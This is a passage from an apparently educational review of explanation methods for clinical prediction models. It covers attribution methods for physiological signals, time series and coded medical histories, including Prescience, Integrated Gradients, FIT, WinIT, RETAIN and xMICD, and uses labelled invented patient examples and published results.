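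A drop in oxygen can change several features computed from the same signal, and separate attributions would split the credit for the drop among them, as usually happens with correlated features. Lundberg and colleagues therefore treated all features from one signal as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so the anaesthetist saw one contribution for oxygen. A single bar cannot show whether the drop was sudden or had lasted for several minutes, so the display also needs the signal itself.

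Grouping features by signal also helps keep readers from counting the same evidence twice. In the invented recording above, the early beat raises RMSSD and also raises the standard deviation from 7 to 190 milliseconds. A display that listed both as reasons would make one odd beat look like two pieces of evidence.

Prescience showed contributions as factors that multiply the odds rather than in log-odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2. Together, these factors multiply the usual odds by 2.4.

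Five anaesthetists tested Prescience on recorded operations. They estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist used Prescience in about half of the cases and saw only the patient's data in the others.

| Accuracy (0.5 is guesswork) | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
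| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the explanations, because the anaesthetists always saw the score and its explanation together. They also did worse than Prescience alone. When they departed from its estimate, they were wrong more often than right, so the explanations evidently didn't help them much to recognise the system's mistakes.

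The test was also easier than real work because oxygen fell soon after about a third of the chosen moments, compared with only 1.7% of moments in a closely related dataset. An operating room would therefore have many more false alarms for every real one. University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) said the team still planned to refine the system before hospitals could use it. More recent work, such as Baek, Park and colleagues' *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (2026), studies children and includes a test on outside data, which Prescience lacked.

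### Explanations of seizure predictions

Predicting a seizure half an hour ahead is much harder than estimating who is at risk, because nobody knows what the EEG should look like at that point. Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, studied what explanations can achieve here. They trained separate models for each of 40 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, using each patient's first three seizures, and tested them on 104 later seizures in total. Two of the three kinds of model used handcrafted features, while the third, a group of convolutional networks, took the cleaned EEG directly as input.

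| Model | Input | Seizures predicted | False alarms per hour | Patients with results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Features | 13% | 0.40 | 5 of 40 |
| 15 support vector machines | Features | 17% | 0.87 | 7 of 40 |
| 3 convolutional networks | EEG | 4% | 0.18 | 3 of 40 |

None of these models is fit for clinical use. The researchers then chose patients with good and bad results and showed explanations to ten data scientists and ten clinicians. The explanations included SHAP values, regression weights, counterfactuals and plots of the model's output over time.

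The time plots were the most intuitive. Counterfactuals were irrelevant because patients can't choose to change their brain waves. No clinician objected that the more complex models were opaque. When the researchers used LIME to mark the parts of the EEG that had influenced the networks, the clinicians found no pattern in the marked parts.

The most productive discussion concerned one patient for whom the logistic regression had predicted both test seizures. Five of the model's seven features involved gamma waves, the fastest in the EEG. The clinicians were suspicious, and one said that "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact". Their reason was that scalp electrodes capture gamma waves poorly, while twitching muscles produce signals at similar frequencies.

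Pinto and colleagues tested this suspicion by retraining the model several times, each time with only one measure, such as the power of a single frequency band. Before one seizure, slow and fast waves worked about equally well. Before the other, most measures followed a similar course, though some would have caused more false alarms. Muscle activity should appear mainly in the fast waves, so the researchers concluded that the model had not merely detected twitches. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the test involved two seizures in one patient, there was no video to check for movement, and a shifting electrode can also disturb slow waves.

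The clinicians also suspected that some models had only learned what time of day a patient tends to have seizures. The researchers therefore compared the logistic regression with a forecast based on time of day alone, counting a seizure as predicted if it fell within a high-risk warning period. The EEG models predicted 29% of seizures with about an hour and a half under warning, while the time-of-day forecast predicted 15% with almost three hours.

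Pinto and colleagues conclude that explanations in this field serve to improve the model, not to justify its decisions. This fits seizure prediction well, because a clinician who can't recognise the warning signs has nothing to compare an explanation with. It is too strong for 2HELPS2B, where experts know what the findings mean.

### Networks that read the signal directly

A formula discards most of a signal, so a network that takes the whole signal as input could in principle be more accurate. It could also use the waveform's shape to tell an early heartbeat from a loose electrode, which RMSSD cannot do.

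The studies here offer little evidence that neural networks outperform other flexible models. In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017) predicted low oxygen during surgery from only the last 60 oxygen readings, taken one per minute. A network that processes readings in order scored 0.866, a convolutional network 0.861, and gradient-boosted trees with the same readings as columns 0.864. Logistic regression scored only 0.747, so the task needed a more flexible model, though not necessarily a network.

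The best network then scored 0.731 on 523 test moments, while anaesthetists scored 0.659. Prescience had scored 0.81 on a test of the same size, in which anaesthetists did as well as they did here, so its thousands of other features probably helped. However, one reading per minute is itself a summary, since an oximeter takes at least 100 readings per second. Erion and colleagues expected that access to those readings would improve the predictions.

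The networks in the study by Pinto and colleagues used a detailed signal and predicted fewer seizures than the feature-based models. But three seizures per patient is very little data for training a network, and the other models had an advantage because their features specified which properties of the EEG to consider.

The loss of meaning with deep networks is clearer. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (2025) notes that the features a deep network extracts from an EEG often have no direct connection to how the brain works. Pinto and colleagues could test the suspicion about muscles because "gamma power" was a column they could remove, whereas a network that takes the EEG itself as input has no such column.

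Explanations of networks can also show patterns that make no medical sense. Erion and colleagues found that the attributions for their convolutional network oscillated regularly while a patient's oxygen rose slowly. They suspected that the network's fixed window or general instability was the cause. They had also used a different attribution method for the networks than for the trees, which could have contributed. Di Martino and Delmastro warn that such methods, mostly borrowed from work on images and text, may miss relationships between signals.

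One compromise is to compute features from the shape of a wave. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a system that uses 23 measurements of the arterial pressure wave to warn of low blood pressure during surgery. In a randomised trial, patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system and 32.7 minutes without it. The trial tested the warnings as a whole, so it doesn't show whether anyone would understand an explanation based on the 23 measurements.

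### What a display should show

An explanation of a signal feature needs enough of the earlier steps for someone to notice a bad value. For the invented patient with the loose electrode, a display could contain these lines:

- Variation between heartbeats (RMSSD): 63 ms, usually 25 ms. Lowered the score by 0.8.
- Signal quality: poor. 7 of 520 beats in the last five minutes are doubtful.
- A strip of the ECG with the doubtful beats marked.
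- Risk with the last clean recording instead: 27%, not 14%.

The strip is the most important part, because a nurse can see at a glance that the trace is noisy, and a doctor can recognise a real extra beat. They can use the count of doubtful beats to decide when to look at the strip. The count should include beats the software has corrected, since correction can also distort the value.

A feature's name should describe what the software measured. "Variation between heartbeats" does this, while "vagal activity" and "stress" are interpretations that may be wrong.

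The last line shows whether the doubtful signal matters. If the risk were 27% with either recording, staff could ignore the problem for now. Here the bad signal has kept the patient's calculated risk below the alert limit, so, as with the asthma fault, no alert would lead anyone to look. The software therefore has to calculate the risk both ways in the background and prompt staff to check the electrodes whenever the two results fall on different sides of the limit.

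## Explaining change over time

Heart rate variability reduces minutes of signal to one number. Many newer ward and intensive care models instead take the measurements themselves in time order, so an explanation of their output also has to show which points in time influenced it.

Suppose the invented patient's creatinine is 150 µmol/L today. It could have risen from 70 in two days, which would mean her kidneys are failing quickly, or it could have been 150 for years. A static row without a trend column looks the same in both cases, but a model that takes the sequence as input can tell them apart. Intensive care staff asked to see such changes.

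Explaining such a model also produces far more numbers. Brown and colleagues showed clinicians a model with 55 features, and their attribution method scores each feature at each time point. With one value an hour for 48 hours, that is 2,640 attributions. In one of their examples, the oxygen delivered 25.8 hours after admission raised the risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did. A doctor would rather know whether the patient's need for oxygen has been rising.

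A trend only shows across several measurements. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give the example of a rule that sells a share just after its price has peaked. Recognising a peak takes three prices in a row, so no single price explains the sale. A method that treats the three prices as separate features ignores their order.

### Integrated Gradients

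Brown and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline patient and moves all the inputs in a straight line towards the real patient's values. Along the way it measures how strongly the output responds to each input. The attribution of input *i* is:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*⁰) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*⁰ + *s*(*x* − *x*⁰)) / ∂*xᵢ*] d*s*

*F* is the model's output, *x* the patient's data and *x*⁰ the baseline. The number *s* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's data. The term in square brackets is the gradient, the change in output per unit change in input *i*, and the integral averages it over the path. Software usually approximates the integral with a few dozen steps.

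The averaging matters because a model's output may no longer change with a feature at the patient's own value. The invented model adds 0.01 to the log-odds for each µmol/L of creatinine from 80 up to 230, and nothing beyond that. For a dialysis patient with a creatinine of 400, the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient attributes nothing to creatinine. On the path from 80 to 400, the gradient is 0.01 for the first 47% and zero afterwards. The average gradient is about 0.0047, and multiplying it by the distance of 320 gives 1.50, the amount creatinine added to the log-odds.

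The attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's, a property called completeness. But they can still be hard to read when the model responds to a trend. Suppose that another version of the invented model calculates the contribution of creatinine like this:

0.005 × (today − 80) + 0.01 × (today − two days ago)

With a baseline of 80 on both days, Integrated Gradients gives these results:

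| Patient's history | Creatinine two days ago | Creatinine today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose from 70 to 150 | +0.10 | +1.05 | +1.15 |
| 150 on both days | −0.70 | +1.05 | +0.35 |

Today's value gets +1.05 in both histories, so a display of only the largest attribution would look the same for failing kidneys and for a stable old problem. The difference is in the older value's attribution, where it is easy to miss. A doctor might also conclude from "−0.70" that a high creatinine two days ago was a good sign, when it only means that creatinine has not risen since.

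### Baselines and gaps in the record

For a sequence, the baseline has to be a series of values over time. If the baseline is the patient's own creatinine, steady at 70, the first history gives 0 for the older value and +1.20 for today's, which is much closer to how a doctor would describe it. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 randomly chosen training patients as the baseline. Medians tend to smooth out individual rises and falls, so this kind of baseline probably resembles a patient whose values change little.

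Real records also have gaps. A nurse may record the respiratory rate every hour, while the laboratory measures creatinine once a day. If the software carries the creatinine result forward, one blood test fills 24 hourly cells. A total contribution of 0.72 could then appear as 24 contributions of 0.03, and a single respiratory rate reading that contributes 0.10 would rank above all of them. The display might also list "creatinine at 3 pm" as a reason, although nobody took blood then.

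Some models avoid this by taking a list of events, each with a variable, a value and a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies models of this type, trained on 48-hour intensive care stays. The natural baseline would be "no event", but the models have no input that means this. The nearest substitute is an event whose internal representation is all zeros. With that baseline, the explanation mainly reflects the fact that someone took a measurement, such as the decision to order the lactate test at night. If the baseline is instead the variable's median value, the explanation reflects how unusual the lactate result was.

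Yeo and colleagues chose the median because it did better in their faithfulness tests. They also tried three explanation methods designed for regular, complete series. Even after adaptation, these did hardly better than chance on the sparse hospital data.

### Masking a stretch of time

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, learns a mask, a grid with a number *m* between 0 and 1 for every feature at every time. It replaces each value *x* with

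*m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × μ

where μ is an average of the same feature's values at neighbouring times. The software searches for a mask that keeps the prediction almost unchanged while protecting only a chosen share of the inputs, such as 10%. The inputs it has to protect are the important ones. A user can raise the share gradually and watch further inputs appear in order of importance.

If the invented patient's last four hourly respiratory rates were 18, 18, 18 and 24, their average would be 19.5. Replacing 24 with 19.5 would lower her predicted risk, so the mask has to leave the last value unchanged. If all four rates were 24, the average would also be 24, and the replacement would change nothing. The method therefore detects changes well but assigns no importance to a steadily high value, even if the model relies on it. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of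 Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses a version that averages only earlier values and has the same limitation.

### Measuring what a new observation adds

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from the moment a prediction changes. Three of them had also worked on the Toronto interviews. Their method, FIT, scores a new observation by how much of the change it accounts for:

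score = KL(*now* ‖ *before*) − KL(*now* ‖ *before plus this observation*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the invented patient's risk rose from 10% to 27% in the past hour, after new respiratory rate and heart rate measurements.

| New information | Risk | Divergence from 27% | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
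| None | 10% | 0.115 | |
| Heart rate only | 12% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Respiratory rate only | 24% | 0.002 | 0.113 |

The respiratory rate alone almost reproduces the new prediction, so FIT gives it most of the credit. To estimate the risk with only one new value, FIT uses a second model to generate plausible values for the others. A negative score means the prediction made with that observation alone is further from the new prediction than the old prediction was. The sign therefore does not show whether an observation raised or lowered the risk.

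FIT measures a value's effect only at the step when it arrives, and Tonekaboni and colleagues say that gradual trends would need an extended version. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduced WinIT to capture delayed effects. WinIT measures how much a prediction changes when a feature is removed over a whole period, and how much it changes when the first step is kept. The difference between the two changes is the importance of the first step. If removing creatinine from Monday to Wednesday changes Wednesday's risk by 12 percentage points, and removing it from Tuesday to Wednesday changes it by 4, Monday's value gets an importance of 8 points. WinIT then averages such differences over several later predictions.

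Leung and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. When the outcome came some time after a spike, WinIT scored 0.996 out of 1, Dynamask 0.502 and FIT 0.002. Without the delay, FIT scored 0.803. The artificial data had a value at every time step, unlike hospital records.

### How RETAIN works

Another approach is to build a model that partly explains itself. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed one for sequences of visits, each with its diagnosis, drug and procedure codes. It makes a prediction in five steps:

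1. It converts each visit *j* into a short list of numbers, *vⱼ*, by adding up a learned list for every code recorded at that visit.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, goes through the visits from the latest to the earliest. It gives each visit one weight, α*ⱼ*. These weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network, also going backwards, gives each visit a list of weights, β*ⱼ*, one for every number in *vⱼ*. These lie between −1 and 1.
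4. The model multiplies each visit's numbers by both sets of weights and adds up the visits: *c* = Σ α*ⱼ* β*ⱼ* ⊙ *vⱼ*, where ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item.
5. A final set of weights, *W*, turns *c* into a risk, as in logistic regression.

Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN to read visits in reverse order because doctors tend to start with the most recent ones. The reverse order may not be essential. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast glucose levels and found no benefit from reversing the order.

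Because the networks affect only the weights, the final sum separates into one contribution for each code at each visit:

ω = α*ⱼ* × *W*(β*ⱼ* ⊙ *eₖ*) × *xⱼₖ*

Here *eₖ* is the learned list for code *k*, and *xⱼₖ* is 1 if visit *j* has that code and 0 otherwise. Suppose each list has only one number, *W* is 1, and the code for an irregular heartbeat has the value 2.0. At the latest visit, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.8, the code contributes 0.7 × 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.12 to the log-odds. At a visit a year earlier, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the same code contributes 0.10. The visit weight α alone explains the prediction poorly, because a heavily weighted visit can lower the predicted risk if β is negative.

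Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 18 months of records from 3,884 people who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. Its AUC was 0.871 (0.5 is chance), the same as an ordinary recurrent network's. Using only counts of the codes, logistic regression scored 0.790 and a small neural network scored 0.826. So roughly half of the gain over logistic regression came with a more flexible model, and the rest probably came from the order of events.

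RETAIN's predictions depend on the order of a patient's visits. For one patient, whose history began with skin problems and ended with heart problems, it predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. However, the basic model uses only the order of visits, not the time between them. Adding dates raised its accuracy by 0.003.

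The contribution formula holds α and β fixed, but both depend on the whole history. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the same record, the total risk dropped to 21.7%, and the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Removing a code can therefore change the risk by more or less than the code's contribution. Choi and colleagues took the lower risk as a hint that proper medication helps, but as with extra oxygen, a predictive model cannot show that.

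### Whether attention weights explain anything

Weights such as α are called attention weights, and many later models contain them. Researchers often display them directly, as if a large weight meant an important input.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention shows which words are important to models that classify text. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise diabetes and the other to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. If attention showed importance, it should rank words much as gradients do. The average agreement between the two rankings in the medical tasks was only 0.38 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

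Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. If a model gives the same answer whether it attends to one set of words or another, neither set can be the explanation. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspect that a few telltale words determined those predictions.

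Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. So they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and gave each set of weights to a simpler model that looks at every word in isolation. Weights that carry real information about which words matter should help the simpler model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms; the best possible score is 1.

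| Attention weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights were clearly better than the alternatives, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. For anaemia, both sets worked equally well, so a doctor would have no reason to prefer either as the explanation. Attention can be informative, but whether it is has to be tested for each model and task.

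*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods exist for that purpose. This is a strong objection to showing raw attention weights on a ward. It applies less to RETAIN's contribution formula, which also includes the codes and the final weights. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, 0.68 to 0.81 in the medical tasks, when the model encoded each word separately, as RETAIN does with visits.

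Attention may also be wrong about timing. In one of Tonekaboni and colleagues' simulations, RETAIN's attention marked the moment of a change little better than chance (0.510, compared with 0.798 for FIT). They report that attention could pick out the right feature but kept marking it long after the change.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually test attributions on real patients by removing inputs and measuring how much the prediction falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those inputs, and despite its name, it should be small.

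Suppose the invented patient's risk is 27%. Without the top-ranked inputs it is 12%, and with only those inputs it is 25%, so comprehensiveness is 0.15 (0.27 − 0.12) and sufficiency is 0.02 (0.27 − 0.25). One way to combine them is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which gives 0.147. If the risk were 26% without a randomly chosen set of inputs and 14% with only that set, the combined score would be about 0.009.

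### The PyHealth benchmark

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this combined score to compare explanation methods in PyHealth, an open-source software library. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and included diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between events. The three tasks were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

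They trained three models for each task: StageNet, which is a recurrent network; a Transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. This gave nine pairs of model and task. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods:

- Integrated Gradients, with 50 steps.
- Chefer's method, which weights attention by gradients, so that attention counts only as far as it affects the output. It works only on the two models with attention, or six pairs.
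- DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for the patient and the baseline in a single pass.
- GIM, which adjusts gradients for the tendency of attention layers to compensate for a disturbance.
- LIME, with 200 altered copies per patient.
- KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model.

A random ranking served as the control. The table shows how often the method in each row scored higher than the method in each column.

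| | Chefer | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | GIM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| SHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 5/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | – | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

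Chefer's method and Integrated Gradients performed best. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three of nine pairs, so a hospital that used either without testing it might show its doctors noise. The success of Chefer's method also helps settle the dispute about attention, because it suggests that attention weights are useful when gradients are used to identify which of them matter.

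Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. They therefore advise against using SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models. This is good advice for checking a whole population, but 300 hours works out at about 8 seconds per sample, which is acceptable for a single alert. The estimate also does not apply to the fast version of SHAP for decision trees.

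The table shows how often each method won but not by how much, and it covers only nine pairs. Some of the models also predicted poorly. The Transformer predicted length of stay with an accuracy of 24%, compared with 58% to 59% for the others, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this is why Chefer's method did badly there. None of the models had an F1 score above 0.17 for ketoacidosis, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of those predictions would be of little use to a doctor.

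Integrated Gradients also did better than most alternatives in Yeo and colleagues' tests on intensive care data. They measured the average fall in the prediction as they replaced more and more of the top-ranked events. For one of their five models, the fall was 0.060 with Integrated Gradients, 0.053 with raw attention, 0.020 with WinIT, 0.019 with Dynamask and 0.002 with a random ranking. In contrast, WinIT and Dynamask had beaten Integrated Gradients on Leung and colleagues' artificial data with delayed effects. The results may differ because the intensive care records are irregular, or because of the changes Yeo and colleagues had to make to run the methods on them.

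### Problems with removing inputs

Removing one measurement from a series rarely removes its information. If a patient's creatinine is 148 in the morning and 150 in the evening, a model without the evening result still has the morning one, which is also high. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore replaced a removed value with the one before it. This erases the rise for the patient whose creatinine went from 70 to 150, but changes nothing for the patient who has had 150 for years. Her creatinine then appears unimportant, even though it adds 0.35 to her log-odds.

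Leung and colleagues compared ways of masking more than the values an explanation method picks. One masks every later value of the feature too, which favours methods that pick early time points, because more of the record is removed. Another masks later values only until the feature has clearly changed. They found that the choice of masking can lead to very different conclusions about which explanation method is best, and they recommend using several ways of masking.

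Yeo and colleagues tried deleting events, replacing them with the median, and replacing them with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. They prefer the last option because they consider it the most realistic. But they had picked the baseline for Integrated Gradients by its score on such tests, so a high score shows that the method suits the test, but a doctor may still need a different baseline.

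### From thousands of numbers to one statement

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to add up each feature's attributions over time, which turns 2,640 numbers into 55. The sum has to keep each attribution's sign. In the creatinine example, the signed totals are +1.15 for the patient with failing kidneys, whose creatinine rose, and +0.35 for the patient whose creatinine was stable. Adding absolute values instead would give 1.15 and 1.75, making the stable creatinine look more important than the rising one.

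A single total can hide a rise followed by a recovery, so separate totals for the last six hours and the time before would often be better. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest naming the period in the explanation, for example by reporting a six-hour decline in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, instead of a single low score.

Yeo and colleagues group measurements into recurring patterns. Their software learns 1,280 patterns from the internals of a trained model, each covering a few variables and up to four time periods. A language model names the patterns from examples. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 names, with average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The patterns were more faithful than any other method's attributions for four of the five models, but much less faithful than Integrated Gradients for the fifth (0.016 compared with 0.067).

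A language model also turned the patterns, and separately the output of Integrated Gradients, into written explanations. The clinicians preferred the text based on patterns for its clinical reasoning and usefulness for action, but saw almost no difference in faithfulness. When the researchers removed the names, the patterns no longer had a clear advantage. They warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source, so good text does not show that the prediction model worked that way.

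A fixed sentence template filled with numbers from the record and the model is easier to check. For the invented patient, it could read: "Creatinine rose from 70 to 150 in two days (3 tests). If it had stayed at 70, the calculated risk would be 10%, not 27%." To get the 10%, the software replaces her creatinine results with a steady 70 and runs the model again, which lowers her log-odds from −1.00 to −2.20. The doctor can see from the number of tests how much evidence there is for the trend. With only one test, the software should not describe a trend.

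## Explaining histories written in medical codes

A creatinine result fits easily into a sentence template because it is a measurement with a unit, but most of the invented patient's nine-year history consists of codes such as E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications). An explanation of a model that uses these codes could list single codes, whole diseases or broader patterns of illness, and the choice affects what seems important.

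### What a code records

The ICD began in 1900 as a list of causes of death. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tenth revision has more than 12,000 codes and the US version, ICD-10-CM, has around 70,000. The codes form a hierarchy of chapters, blocks, three-character categories and finer details. In S52.001A, for example, S means an injury, S52 means a fracture of the forearm, and the remaining characters give details such as the side and the type of visit.

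Diagnosis codes depend on payment and coding practices as well as on the patient's disease. US insurers pay hospitals partly according to these codes, so hospitals have a reason to record every complication that raises the payment. US rules also let hospitals code a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if the patient had it. Outpatient clinics should code the symptom instead, but some enter the suspected disease when they order a test to rule it out.

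Even the type of diabetes can be uncertain. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that established algorithms for identifying diabetes patients mixed up type 1 and type 2 in a children's hospital's records. Some children also had conflicting diagnoses from different visits. A medical team had to review the charts by hand to remove misclassified patients and correct the dates.

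Coding systems also change. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015, so a patient's uncomplicated type 2 diabetes may appear as 250.00 before that date and as E11.9 after it. If a model treats these codes as unrelated, the change may look like a new diagnosis. Conversion tables help, but many codes have no exact counterpart in the other version.

### Columns, vectors and tokens

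The simplest way to give codes to a model is to use one yes-or-no column per code. In an emergency department dataset that Vatiwutipong and colleagues used, this took 25,383 columns, because codes from the current visit and from the previous five years had separate columns. Almost all of these columns are empty for any one patient.

An embedding replaces each code with a list of numbers, chosen so that related codes have similar lists. One method, ICD2Vec, derives 1,024 numbers from each code's written description. Developers usually average the lists for all of a patient's codes. Using embeddings often improves predictions, but doctors can't interpret the numbers.

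Sequence models treat each event as a unit called a token. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a model whose vocabulary includes 65,231 ICD-10 codes, 14,136 ICD-9 codes and about 66,000 drug codes from two different systems. The asthma drug albuterol can appear as several different tokens, depending on how the doctor prescribed it and how the pharmacy coded it. Du and colleagues therefore advise reading the attributions of such tokens together.

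The invented patient shows why. Suppose a model predicts emergency readmission within a year from her coded history alone, and produces these attributions:

| Entry in the record | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +0.40 |
| Emergency visit in the past month | +0.30 |
| Asthma | +0.25 |
| High blood pressure | +0.20 |
| Fall | +0.15 |
| Type 2 diabetes without complications (E11.9) | +0.10 |
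| Type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (E11.65) | +0.10 |
| Type 2 diabetes with low blood sugar (E11.649) | +0.10 |
| Type 2 diabetes with eye disease (E11.319) | +0.10 |
| Type 2 diabetes with nerve damage (E11.40) | +0.10 |
| Long-term use of insulin (Z79.4) | +0.10 |

A display of the top five reasons would leave out diabetes, even though the six diabetes entries together contribute 0.60, more than anything else in her record.

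### Grouping codes

Grouping by the ICD hierarchy would capture only five of the six entries. Z79.4 is in a different chapter, so grouping by the first three characters gives diabetes 0.50 instead of 0.60. A phenotype could include the insulin, because it is a definition of a disease that can combine diagnoses, drugs and test results from anywhere in the record. Ready-made groupings also exist, including the Charlson index, with 17 groups of diseases, the Elixhauser index, with 31, and CCSR, a US government system with more than 500.

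The simplest way to calculate a group's attribution is to add up those of its members, but this fails for methods that remove one code at a time. Suppose a patient has six diabetes codes, and the model adds 0.60 once if any diabetes code is present. Removing one code changes nothing because five are left, so all six get zero. Shapley values handle this case correctly by averaging each code's contribution over every order in which the codes could be added. The first diabetes code added gets the full 0.60, and each of the six comes first in a sixth of the orders, so each gets 0.10 and the group gets 0.60.

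But the sum of Shapley values can mislead when the group interacts with a feature outside it. Suppose instead that the model adds 0.60 only for patients who have both pneumonia and at least one diabetes code. The diabetes codes get credit only if pneumonia comes before all six of them, which happens in one-seventh of the orders.

| Calculation | Pneumonia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has one diabetes code | 0.30 | 0.30 |
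| She has six, and their Shapley values are added up | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| She has six, and they enter and leave as one group | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Simple addition makes diabetes appear less important the more thoroughly her clinic codes it. Treating the group as a single player, as Prescience did with features from the same signal, avoids this. It also leaves fewer combinations to calculate, but the developer has to choose the groups beforehand, and changing them requires a new calculation.

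### Similarity to a group instead of membership

Developers can also group codes before training, so the model receives one column per group. Every column then has a readable name, but a yes-or-no column treats mild and severe forms of a disease alike. Vatiwutipong and colleagues designed xMICD to keep the names and restore some of the detail.

Each group gets an anchor, the code that is most similar on average to the others in the group. The software then measures the similarity *sᵢⱼ* between each of the patient's codes *i* and each anchor *j*, using their ICD2Vec embeddings, and rescales it:

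*s*′*ᵢⱼ* = (*sᵢⱼ* − min*ⱼ* *sᵢⱼ*) / (max*ⱼ* *sᵢⱼ* − min*ⱼ* *sᵢⱼ*)

The anchor closest to a code gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. For each anchor, the patient receives the highest value that any of her codes produced. With invented similarities, two codes and three anchors give:

| | Diabetes anchor | Kidney anchor | Lung anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
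| Type 2 diabetes, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asthma, similarity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Asthma, rescaled | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| **Patient's value** | **1** | **0.5** | **1** |

A patient gets a value of 0.5 for kidney disease without a kidney diagnosis. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that such a value is neither a probability nor a measure of severity.

xMICD was tested on 418,490 emergency visits and on intensive care stays from hospitals not used in training. The table shows accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

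| Input to the model | Critical outcome, boosted trees | Critical outcome, neural network | Death in intensive care, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per code | 0.861 | 0.774 | 0.841 |
| Elixhauser groups, yes or no | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| CCSR groups, yes or no | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.830 |
| ICD2Vec average | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.833 |
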